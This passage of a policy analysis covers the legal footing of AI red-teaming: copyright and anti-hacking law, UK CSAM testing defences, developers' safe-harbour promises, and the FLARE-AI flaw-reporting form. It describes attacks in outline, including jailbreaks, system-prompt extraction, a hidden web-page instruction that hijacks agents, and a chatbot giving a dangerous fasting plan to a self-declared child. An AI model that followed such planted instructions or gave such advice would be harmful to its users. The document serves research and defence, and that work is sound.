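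As a fallback, NTIA asked Perlmutter to interpret the existing exemption for security research to include at least some AI research, on the theory that a biased or infringing output can itself be a security flaw. She declined. Nobody had asked for that exemption to be expanded, and its condition about permission would have excluded most of these researchers anyway. The Justice Department's charging policy uses the same definition of security research, so her answer suggests that prosecutors may not read "security flaw" to include bias either, though it doesn't bind them.

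### Less than an exemption

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the reasons for the refusal as good news, because the Office "clarified that common AI research techniques alone do not violate" section 1201. The Center hosts the Hacking Policy Council, which had argued for the exemption. The summary gets the direction of the decision right but slightly overstates it. Perlmutter wrote that the techniques were "unlikely" to fall under the rule, and she repeatedly limited her findings to the evidence before her.

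An exemption would have been a regulation, so a circumvention claim against a researcher who met its conditions would have failed whether or not her technique counted as circumvention. The Register's analysis is an expert opinion about what the statute means, which a court would probably take seriously but could disagree with. The Register based her finding about valid logins on what "most" federal trial courts had decided, so some had decided otherwise. A judge might also prefer NTIA's view of system prompts, so extracting them is the riskiest of the common techniques under this law.

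The findings cover only the techniques the supporters described. They don't help someone who breaks into a login system, and they barely address AI built into a car or a phone, because nobody offered evidence about such devices.

In some respects the opinion is more useful to researchers than an exemption, because it doesn't expire after three years and it applies to anyone who uses the techniques, including people who could not prove a research purpose. Exemptions under this procedure also don't lift the separate ban on distributing tools for breaking locks. If a chatbot's safeguards are not locks, publishing a program that writes jailbreaks shouldn't violate that ban either. Perlmutter warned that an exemption might have done harm by implying that people it didn't cover were breaking the law when they probably were not.

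### The 2027 proceeding

The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round on 9 June 2026. Any new exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The existing exemption for good-faith security research looks likely to be renewed. It is listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, and on 28 October 2026 the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption for which she received a petition, except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption will need a full review because opponents objected.

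The same notice groups the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. The U.S. Copyright Office's public summary, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, names only one class, on software repair, so it doesn't show whether the other nine include AI research. Supporters of each class must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March.

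If AI researchers do have a class this time, they will need better evidence than in 2024. The most useful witness would be someone who gave up a specific test because a lawyer advised that it might violate section 1201. The researchers would also have to answer Perlmutter's concern, raised at the end of her analysis, that earlier exemptions were for people working on things they had acquired lawfully, whereas AI researchers want to work on other companies' servers. She would have to consider the risk of abuse and the cost of the computing researchers use, which might make companies less willing to offer free or cheap access.

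### Breach of contract

The researcher with the bomb story has probably not committed a federal computer crime or broken a digital lock, but she has broken the contract she accepted when she opened her account. None of the protections described so far changes that. At a hearing in April 2024, a representative of copyright owners told the Copyright Office that it "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability". Perlmutter agreed that contracts and the way platforms enforce them were what restricted the research.

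Good faith is generally no defence to a claim for breach of contract, because the court looks at what the parties agreed and whether one of them broke the agreement. A researcher who wins an argument about the meaning of "authorisation" under the CFAA can therefore still be liable for breach.

The company will usually struggle to prove a loss. A few hundred prompts cost a developer very little, and the evaluator may have paid for them as a customer. The serious damage comes later, when she publishes and the company loses customers or reputation, but that loss results more from her findings than from how she obtained them.

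A court drew a similar distinction in a case about social media. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had broken X's terms of service by collecting posts automatically and had violated the CFAA, and it sought compensation for the loss of advertisers. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. The decision is encouraging for evaluators, but the group had to pay lawyers to get it, and many individual researchers could not afford to.

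A developer can seek a court order or close a researcher's account without proving lost business. If the contract requires the researcher to cover the developer's losses, as Anthropic's consumer terms do, she may also have to argue about what counts as a loss.

The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, a federal law, gives individual customers some protection when they publish. It voids clauses in standard-form contracts that prohibit or penalise honest reviews and performance assessments of a product. If a company used a clause about "reputational harms" against an accurate report on its chatbot, the clause might be void. The Act protects only what the researcher publishes, so it doesn't permit her to test in ways the contract forbids. It also allows companies to keep trade secrets confidential.

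A company can remove the contract risk by promising not to sue, and a legislature could override the terms, but the Copyright Office can do neither.

### Material that is illegal to make

A developer can waive its own legal claims, but it can't give anyone permission to commit a crime. This matters most for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Developers and child-protection groups need to know whether an image model will produce CSAM, and the direct way to find out is to prompt the model for it. If the model doesn't refuse, the tester ends up with an image that is illegal to make or possess.

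In the United States, a researcher who gets a chatbot to describe how to build a bomb, and then reports the problem, has generally broken only a contract. But if the chatbot produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the output itself is illegal, and neither a bug bounty nor a pre-release testing contract changes that. Sending the image to the developer as evidence may be a further offence, which affects how reporting forms should handle such cases.

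The UK has passed a law to allow this kind of testing. Lord Hanson, the minister responsible, proposed it in November 2025. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the new clauses concern tests of AI models for extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Hanson told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for creating illegal images, and that official permission to test would come with rigorous conditions.

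Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a Secretary of State, a senior government minister, create defences for people the minister has authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". The testing must investigate either whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether a technology could be used to create it. The first purpose would cover testing a program built for abusers, and the second would cover testing a general image model.

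The Act does not say who may qualify. A minister could authorise a developer, a child-protection charity or a university researcher, or could limit the scheme to a few organisations. Regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, let the minister suspend or withdraw it, and require fees to recover the government's costs. A fee could be a much greater burden for an independent researcher than for a large AI company.

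Section 112 lists the offences that a defence may cover. For England and Wales they include:

- making, sharing or possessing indecent photographs of children, and possessing other prohibited images of them;
- possessing extreme pornography, or possessing or publishing pornography that shows strangulation;
- sharing intimate images, and creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults;
- publishing obscene material, and possessing a guide to abusing children.

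Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists. Ministers can change them by regulation, but they currently contain no terrorism or computer-hacking offences. This defence would not cover a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will write a terrorist manual.

The lists also include a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a CSAM image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It might apply to a tester who retrains an ordinary model to find out how easily an abuser could do the same. The offence has its own defences, including one for acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime and one for helping Ofcom, the communications regulator, with its online safety work. The tester would have to prove that a defence applied, and that defence would not cover any illegal images the model produced. According to an August 2026 copy of the Act, the offence was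 not yet in force.

The testing provisions are in force, but they do not by themselves permit anyone to test. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, reports that the Act became law on 29 April 2026 and that only some provisions took effect on 29 June. Sections 111 and 112 were among them, and they allow ministers to make regulations. A tester has a defence only after ministers have made those regulations and authorised her under them. Until then, the ordinary offences apply to her in full.

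In a policy paper on the bill, the UK government explained that it left so much to regulations because officials were still developing the testing scheme and wanted to be able to punish an authorised tester who seriously breached safety conditions. They were considering other penalties but kept the option of a new criminal offence, punishable by at most a fine. An authorised tester who is protected from prosecution over the image itself could therefore still be prosecuted for storing it carelessly.

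The UK scheme is much narrower than a safe harbour for good-faith research. Researchers need the government's approval before they begin, whereas under the Justice Department's charging policy anyone can test first and explain their good faith afterwards. Prior approval is easier to defend for CSAM than for most AI research, because an open exception would give abusers an excuse and the images can harm real children whose photographs were used to make them. But it lets the government decide who may test, and an independent researcher who suspects a problem can't lawfully confirm it by generating an image.

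United States federal law leaves less room for testing. It prohibits making, distributing or possessing CSAM, including computer-generated images that are virtually indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. A person charged with possession has a narrow defence if she had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This might protect someone who came across an image by accident, but it would be a poor basis for a testing programme, which may need hundreds of attempts to measure how often a model fails.

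State law offers some protection, such as Arkansas's carve-out for testing. But a state can't excuse a federal crime, so a tester in Arkansas who produced a synthetic child abuse image could still face federal charges. An exemption under section 1201 would not have helped either. The Hacking Policy Council had cited making a model produce such material as an example of research that the existing security exemption might not cover. But even if the Register had granted everything the Council asked for, allowing the researcher to bypass the digital lock, the researcher would still have broken the law by possessing the result.

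## What should a safe harbour promise, and on what conditions?

A developer can promise not to use its contract, anti-hacking law or copyright law against people who test its models in good faith, though it can't excuse a crime. The value of that promise depends on how clearly it states which tests it covers, who will judge a researcher's conduct, whether she can keep her account and when she may publish.

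Existing texts differ on what a safe harbour should promise and on what conditions. Longpre and colleagues drafted model commitments in 2024 for AI companies to adopt. HackerOne offers its customers two standard statements: the Gold Standard Safe Harbor of 2022, for conventional security research, and the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, launched on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Anthropic's bug bounty policy, in its version of 7 May 2026, shows what one large developer promises.

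The fifth text is an EU code, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter, which is for the most advanced models, includes a promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators. The full wording is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

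| Question | Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne Gold Standard | HackerOne AI statement | Anthropic bug bounty | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tests does it cover? | Any behaviour of an in-scope system, including behaviour the usage policy forbids | Security research on conventional systems | Tests for flaws or unintended outcomes in the company's own AI systems | Security of infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks or harmful content | Tests for systemic risks by evaluators the company selects |
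| What does the company give up? | Legal action and threats, and conflicting terms of service | Legal action, reporting the researcher, and conflicting terms of service | Legal action, reporting the researcher, and conflicting terms of service | Legal action | Legal and technical retaliation |
| Who decides what good faith is? | Not the company alone | Both sides, guided by common practice | Not stated | Anthropic alone | Not stated, but there are five conditions |
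| Can the company withdraw protection afterwards? | Not stated | No | Not stated | Not for vulnerabilities already reported | Not stated |
| Are accounts safe? | Reasonable efforts, an appeal and reinstatement | No promise | No promise | No promise | Yes, from retaliation |
| How long can publication wait? | An agreed period, usually 90 days | No limit stated | No limit stated | Until Anthropic confirms in writing | Usually 30 business days at most |

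### Tests and legal claims

The Gold Standard defines good faith in almost the same words as the Justice Department, so it covers only tests for a "security flaw or vulnerability". HackerOne's AI statement also covers tests for any "unintended outcome" and includes the safety of a system's users as a legitimate aim. It would therefore protect someone who checks a hiring model for bias.

The AI statement also leaves out the word "solely". Under the Gold Standard, a researcher must access a computer solely for good-faith testing, which could exclude a journalist who also wants a story. Anthropic is stricter still, requiring testers to have the "sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability and reporting it to the company.

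Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts from its bounty and asks people to email those to a separate address. Many companies have similar exclusions. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outsiders. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaking, only 3 accepted it. Harmful or insecure output was out of scope in 12 cases and in scope in 10.

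Piao and colleagues quote one of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This makes sense when an adult tricks a chatbot into swearing at him, but less so when a child asks a chatbot for help and gets dangerous advice, because the harm begins in the child's own session.

The texts also differ in how they give up legal claims. Under the 2024 model commitments, the company promises not to bring a claim under the DMCA, declares the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws, and waives any terms of service that would forbid it. The declaration matters because CFAA cases depend on whether access was authorised. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but its bounty policy doesn't waive its usage policy. A researcher could therefore be safe from a lawsuit but still in breach of contract, which gives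 the company grounds to close her account.

The EU Code rules out "any legal or technical retaliation" over an evaluator's tests or publications if she meets five conditions. She must not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- intentionally access or use other people's confidential data in violation of EU law;
- intentionally use her access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety;
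- use her findings to threaten anyone;
- depart from the company's published disclosure procedure.

The repeated word "intentionally" allows for honest mistakes. An evaluator who comes across confidential data, for example, keeps her protection if she collects only what she needs, doesn't share it, and deletes it as soon as the law allows.

The EU promise is generous, but it appears to cover few people. It refers to independent evaluators who get free access from a company to look for systemic risks after a model's release. The company chooses them using criteria it must publish. Someone who signs up for an ordinary account and starts testing probably has no protection. The Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Companies must consider other risks too.

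### Who judges good faith?

As it did in 2024, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. It says it will generally presume good faith if she follows its rules. But the rules require her to obey every applicable law at all times, so she could lose that presumption over a minor violation.

The obvious objection is that companies would be judging their own critics. A company will always make the first judgement, since it decides whether to sue, so it is important that someone else can overrule it. Longpre and colleagues say that the company must not be the only judge, and they expect researchers to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. Their model commitments also forbid a company from limiting research on the grounds that it may be against the company's interests. Anthropic's policy and HackerOne's AI statement have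 no such clause.

HackerOne's guide to its two statements says that a company should not decide alone. The company and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. The guide doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute if they still disagree. Its advice refers to security research, and the AI statement doesn't repeat it. Researchers who test for harmful output have fewer established practices to cite than people who test websites.

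The EU Code's non-retaliation clause doesn't specify who decides whether an evaluator met its conditions either. But most of those conditions concern the evaluator's actions, such as whether she disrupted a service, which an outsider can check more easily than her motives.

If protection is decided after the event, a researcher learns whether she had it only once she has taken the risk. HackerOne's AI statement and Anthropic both invite her to ask first if she is unsure. That is sensible in a borderline case, but she has to tell the company what she plans to test.

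The guide says that a company can't withdraw protection retroactively unless there is clear evidence of bad faith, in which case the guide treats protection as never having applied. A company that regretted its promise could therefore dispute the researcher's good faith instead of withdrawing protection, so the strength of the rule depends on who judges bad faith.

Researchers may also lose protection if the policy changes halfway through their work. Anthropic may change its policy at any time. It promises that the old version will still apply to vulnerabilities already reported, but makes no such promise about tests that researchers have run and not yet reported. HackerOne's AI statement covers research "reported to us while this program is active", so a researcher who tests for two months might not be covered if the programme closes before she reports. It would be fairer to apply the policy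 in force on the day of the test.

### Protecting accounts

A promise not to sue doesn't keep a researcher's account open, a point made in a Knight First Amendment Institute post that shares several authors with the 2024 paper.

HackerOne's AI statement may help a little. It exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service, so a company that adopts it would have less reason to treat a test as a breach. But many companies can suspend accounts for other reasons, and the statement doesn't require them to restore a suspended account.

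The EU Code's ban on "technical retaliation" would naturally cover closing an evaluator's account because of her findings. It is less clear that the ban would protect someone suspended by an automated filter before anyone at the company knew who she was. The company could say that it was enforcing its ordinary rules and had not retaliated.

Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to build a technical safe harbour. One is advance approval, in which the developer lets trusted bodies, such as universities and non-profits, decide who may test its models. The developer gives each body its own API keys (codes that identify a customer's software to the developer), and the body gives access to researchers it has vetted. If someone misuses a key, the developer can trace it to the body that issued it, and that body is responsible.

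The paper suggests a trial through the National AI Research Resource, a United States programme in which companies already give researchers computing credits. It cites a precedent from social media, where the University of Michigan acted as the intermediary for independent research on Meta's user data.

Advance approval spreads the work of checking applicants and takes the decision away from the company whose product they want to test. The developer still chooses the partners and could leave out its critics. Longpre and colleagues would let the national programme help select them. Even then, a university that has to answer for any misuse may turn down the tests that look most alarming. The special keys would also show the developer which requests came from testers, so it could treat them differently from ordinary customers' requests.

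The other design is independent appeal. The developer suspends accounts as usual, but a researcher can ask an impartial reviewer to look at the decision. In an appendix, the paper combines this with a registration form, on which she gives her institution, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics she intends to test. It would work like this:

1. An automated system flags her account, and the developer looks for her form. If there isn't one, it can suspend her.
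2. If there is a form, the developer checks whether she belongs to a recognised institution, whether her prompts fit her plan and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.
3. If it still has concerns, it can suspend her, and it then contacts her institution or supervisor with its reasons.
4. She can appeal to the reviewer, who works to published criteria and a deadline of, for example, 30 days.

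Appeals are easier for developers to accept, because they can block a suspicious account immediately and correct mistakes later. But a researcher may lose a month's work, which is a serious loss if the developer changes the model in the meantime. The institutional check would also exclude some people, probably including Reid Southen, the artist whose suspensions by Midjourney are the paper's main example.

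A developer could use both designs, with advance approval for long or alarming projects and appeals for everyone else. The developer would also need to let unaffiliated researchers register, perhaps by showing earlier published work instead of a university address.

### When can researchers publish?

The model commitments let researchers publish after a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days from the report, unless publication would break the law. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it confirms in writing that they may, and its policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. Anthropic does promise never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations.

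The EU Code sets the firmest limit on publication delays. A company's disclosure procedure must rule out delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. The exception is reasonable for a method of getting weapons instructions out of a model, but the company will be the first to decide whether it applies.

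Under the Code, disclosing a flaw on a timetable agreed in advance also does not count as a threat. Companies understandably refuse to protect people who use a flaw for blackmail, and Anthropic requires that reports be "unconditional" and involve no threats. Without the Code's rule, a researcher might worry that saying "I will publish on 30 May" counts as a threat, which could undermine any deadline.

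### One test under each text

In a hypothetical case, an adult researcher opens an ordinary chatbot account, says she is 14 and asks how to lose weight quickly. In 12 of 40 conversations, the chatbot gives her a plan for a dangerous fast. An automated system then suspends her account. She reports the problem to the company on 1 March and publishes her results on 30 May, 90 days later, without the fasting plans. She used nobody else's data and produced nothing illegal.

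The 2024 model commitments would help the researcher most. They cover behaviour that a usage policy forbids, so the company could not sue her if she had followed its disclosure policy. It would have to offer her an appeal and restore her account if her research was in good faith. She could publish after 90 days if that was the agreed period. Her position would be weaker if the company used the registration scheme and she had not filled in the form.

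The Gold Standard probably would not protect her, since bad diet advice isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. HackerOne's AI statement would protect her, because the advice is presumably an unintended outcome and she was trying to make the chatbot safer for its users. The company could not sue her for breaking its usage policy, but it would not have to reopen her account.

Her right to publish under the AI statement is less certain. The statement doesn't mention publication, so she would have to read the rest of the programme's rules. If those rules required permission to publish, she could argue that the exemption from restrictive terms covers publication. The company could reply that it covers only testing.

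If the chatbot were Claude, the safe harbour in Anthropic's bounty policy probably wouldn't cover her, because harmful content is out of scope. She could email the address for safety problems, but the policy makes no legal promise about those emails. Anthropic's separate bounty for model safety wouldn't suit her either, because it is for universal jailbreaks and everyone who joins must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Even if the company accepted her report as a vulnerability, she would have broken its rules by publishing without written confirmation.

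The EU Code would protect her only if the company had selected her as an evaluator, and it had not, since she used an ordinary account. Her subject also fits the Code awkwardly, because the Code defines harmful manipulation as distorting the behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, although public mental health is on a longer list of risks that companies should consider. A selected evaluator who ran the same test as part of her work could have published by about mid-April, and the company could not have closed her account in response.

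Under OpenAI's rules, she might earn a reward but have no clear protection. Dangerous advice to a self-declared child could well count as the direct path to harm that OpenAI's safety bounty requires, though the flaw would also need a specific remedy. If the safe harbour in the older rules of OpenAI's security bounty still applies, she would need permission to publish. OpenAI only "aims" to give that permission within 90 days, so she might still be waiting on 30 May.

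Of these texts, only the 2024 model commitments cover lawsuits, account access and publication dates for evaluators the company did not invite. The commitments are a proposal, so evaluators can rely on them only if the company adopts them.

### Could misusers claim protection?

Someone collecting instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reply in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that hostile states will find the flaws anyway, and that a safe harbour protects only people who follow strict rules. They even say that safety testing adds no safety risks.

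That is too strong, because a tester who publishes a working jailbreak can help people who would never have found it themselves. The 2024 paper, by the same three researchers and 20 others, is more cautious. It acknowledges that some people will think the risks of misuse outweigh the benefits, and calls for more evidence on the trade-off.

The argument about strict rules is convincing for the promise not to sue. The promise depends on what a person does, and someone who wants to exploit a flaw has no reason to report it. That person would fail the conditions, and the developer could still monitor, suspend and sue them.

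Protecting accounts is riskier, because someone misusing the model may keep their access while the company works out who they are. Letting researchers appeal after a suspension largely avoids this problem. With advance approval, an approved researcher could still do harm before anyone noticed. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer could reasonably ask for closer supervision as well as approval.

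### Third parties and prosecutors

A company can give up only its own legal claims. HackerOne's AI statement covers systems the company owns or controls, and states that it doesn't bind anyone else. Many AI products involve more than one company. If the 14-year-old's chatbot were a homework app built on another firm's model, the app's maker could promise not to sue the researcher, but the model's developer could still object that she had broken its usage policy.

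The model commitments and HackerOne's AI statement both commit the company to making it known that a researcher acted in good faith if someone other than the company takes legal action against her. HackerOne's version applies only if she asks, and only as far as the company has the information.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, goes further in its bug bounty programme. Before it shares the substance of a report with another affected company, it tells the researcher and gets that company to commit to not taking legal action against her. It reveals her identity only with her written permission. An app maker could do the same before forwarding a report to the model's developer. This would not help if the developer had already identified her from its own records.

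Prosecutors can also act without the company's consent. GitHub promises not to notify the police about good-faith or accidental violations, and both of HackerOne's statements include a promise not to report the researcher. A declaration that the researcher's access was authorised should help her against a hacking charge too, but it can't make illegal material lawful. Longpre and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that governments themselves provide protection from criminal charges.

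### How many companies have adopted these promises?

The number of AI developers that have adopted HackerOne's AI statement is not public. HackerOne (2026) named Anthropic as a customer when it launched the statement, but it named no adopters, and its guide doesn't list any. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy, the fields for both standard statements are blank, which doesn't prove that Anthropic has rejected them. But the policy gives Anthropic the final say on good faith, which HackerOne advises against.

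HackerOne calls the older Gold Standard "widely adopted". The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (pwnkit, 2026) gives a rough figure of 29%, or 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account. The audit comes from the makers of an automated hacking tool, who have not released their data, and it covers all kinds of organisations. It also found that 135 of the programmes had paused submissions. A researcher can't easily report to a paused programme, and the AI statement protects only research reported while a programme is active.

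The AI statement may spread more slowly than the Gold Standard, because HackerOne switches the Gold Standard on for every new programme, while customers must opt in to the AI statement. Customers who opt in can't switch it off without going through HackerOne, which gives researchers a little more certainty.

A broader study by Piao and colleagues, which predates the AI statement, found that 36% of 264 companies had no public way to report a vulnerability, and that only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of those 48 policies, 67% had some kind of safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the policies that did not mention AI. Together, that is roughly 54 companies, or about one in five. The number that protect safety research must be smaller, because a policy can contain a safe harbour and still exclude jailbreaks and harmful output, as Anthropic's does.

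Klyman and colleagues report that some companies support the idea of a safe harbour for AI research but have cautious legal departments. Several said they would not change their policies until a government made them. A company that makes the promise alone takes on some legal risk, and much of the benefit goes to researchers and the public.

Companies have an incentive to sign the EU Code because it offers a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. By 4 August 2025, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it, among others, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter (European Commission, 2025). Some large developers have therefore accepted a ban on retaliation, a limit on publication delays and some protection for accounts. They may have accepted these terms more readily because they choose which evaluators benefit.

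## How should AI flaws be reported, shared and published?

Researchers protected by a safe harbour still need somewhere to send their findings. The FLARE-AI paper is the most detailed study of their options. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, then built a form whose reports can go to many of them. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and the child-safety group Thorn.

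### Twelve reporting systems

Some of the 12 systems belong to developers and security bodies that earlier sections describe. Among the others, MITRE ATLAS collects attacks on AI systems, and 0DIN is Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC are public records of AI failures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has written a reporting framework that some governments, such as the Dutch, use internally, but the public cannot yet use it to file reports.

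| System | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
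| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
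| AIID | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 9 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Three systems accept anonymous reports, eight coordinate with other organisations and nine offer a route to publication. These counts come from forms examined between July 2025 and January 2026, so they exclude the safety bounty that OpenAI launched in March 2026.

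They identified five problems. The first is that the right reporting form is hard to find, which they think is part of the reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even more had not heard of CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE's system. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report.

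Someone who finds a reporting form may not be able to tell whether it covers the flaw she wants to report. Several of OpenAI's channels can cover the same problem, for example, while other reporting systems accept only incidents or only vulnerabilities. The databases also classify harm differently, which makes their records hard to combine.

Many forms also have no fields for details that developers need. A report that "Claude" gave a bad answer doesn't help Anthropic's engineers much, because Claude comes in several versions and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. Engineers need to know which version the reporter used and how they reached it, and sometimes which country they were in, because local law may matter. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

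The paper found little evidence that developers publish the flaw reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models could have the same flaw. Coordinators said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide how urgent it is, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about this.

The last problem is that some evidence, such as CSAM, is illegal to possess or send. Only AIID, of the 12, gave reporters guidance on this, although Google sends people to a separate process for illegal content.

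### How the FLARE-AI form works

FLARE-AI accepts any flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system, so reporters don't have to know the difference between a hazard and a vulnerability. They begin by answering three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve CSAM, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the CSAM question, the form stops and refers them to the appropriate authorities. The answers to the other two questions sort the report into one of four types, and the type determines which questions follow.

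| | Someone could misuse the flaw | Misuse is not the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has happened | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

Flaw reports are harder to sort than they seem. The paper includes a sample report on an attack that used carefully chosen queries to work out part of the internal structure of OpenAI's models. Its answer to the question about harm is yes, though the attack seems to have been a research demonstration. Another reporter might have called it a vulnerability and been shown different questions.

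Longpre and colleagues list six required fields for a flaw report: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Some answers can make up to two more fields required. The reporter can also add her contact details.

Everything else is optional, and the form shows only what is relevant. It includes questions about an attacker's methods only if misuse is plausible. If the reporter selects ChatGPT, she sees links to OpenAI's policies, which help her identify the rule the behaviour may have broken. As a result of the consultation, the label on that question changed from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original sounded as though the reporter was admitting to breaking a rule.

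A full report has up to 30 fields, including the steps to reproduce the flaw, the results of repeated trials, and a session number that lets the developer find the conversation in its records. The reporter can also say whether and when she intends to publish.

The result is a file in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so other programs can interpret it. A developer's software could identify the affected model and send the report to the right team. FLARE-AI can also convert the file into the formats that CERT/CC, AVID and CISA use.

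In the last of the form's eight steps, the reporter sees a list of suggested recipients based on her answers and chooses who gets the report. She can also download the file and send it herself. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

### One flaw, five recipients

Suppose a researcher hides an instruction in a web page and finds that it hijacks agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The flaw is transferable because it affects several developers' systems. Nobody has been harmed yet. She wants to report it to all three companies, CERT/CC and AVID. The survey's figures show how many form fields she would have to fill in.

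| Recipient | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 |
| **Five separate reports** | **36–37** | **62–87** |
| **One FLARE-AI report** | **6** | **17–30** |

If the page had already stolen someone's files, she might also report the incident to MITRE ATLAS and AIID, which would mean filling in 22 more required fields. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more, but gives no timings to support this.

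Comparing 36 fields with six exaggerates how much work she saves, because many of the 36 are for the same name, email address and description, which she can paste in. She probably saves more by not having to find five forms and read five sets of rules.

The six required answers may also be too few to be useful. They could leave out how often the attack works, and OpenAI's safety bounty requires a success rate of at least 50% for this kind of hijacking. CERT/CC, whose form requires 13 answers, might have to ask her for the rest. She would do better to complete the optional fields and give a separate success rate for each agent. Academics in the consultation were unsure whether to select every affected model individually and wanted a way to show how common a flaw was across developers.

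### CSAM reports

Child-safety organisations worried that a reporting form could itself distribute illegal images. They also pointed out that a reporter might classify a CSAM case as harm to children or a human-rights violation and never select "sexualisation". FLARE-AI therefore shows its warning for all of these categories, as well as asking the question at the start.

They recommended making two reports. A reporter would first send the prompts and images to a body such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, following its instructions. She would then send FLARE-AI a report without any of that material. Some experts wanted to remove the free-text boxes from this second report, so that she could only name the model and state that there was a CSAM risk.

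The released version blocks CSAM reports and gives only the referral. This is the more cautious choice, but the developer won't learn through FLARE-AI that its model can produce such images. Allowing reports without free text or attachments would fix this at little extra risk, if lawyers in each country approved the wording. The authors acknowledge that guidance on a form doesn't settle whether a researcher is liable for the test itself.

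### Use since the launch

Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found. They complained about unclear terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and Longpre and colleagues fixed these problems. The sessions showed that people could use the form, but did not test whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The team leaves those questions to future research.

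The consultation was also limited, because most of its 49 participants came from North America and Europe, and 12 worked at the same universities as some of the authors. The authors warn that small developers may struggle to connect their systems to the form.

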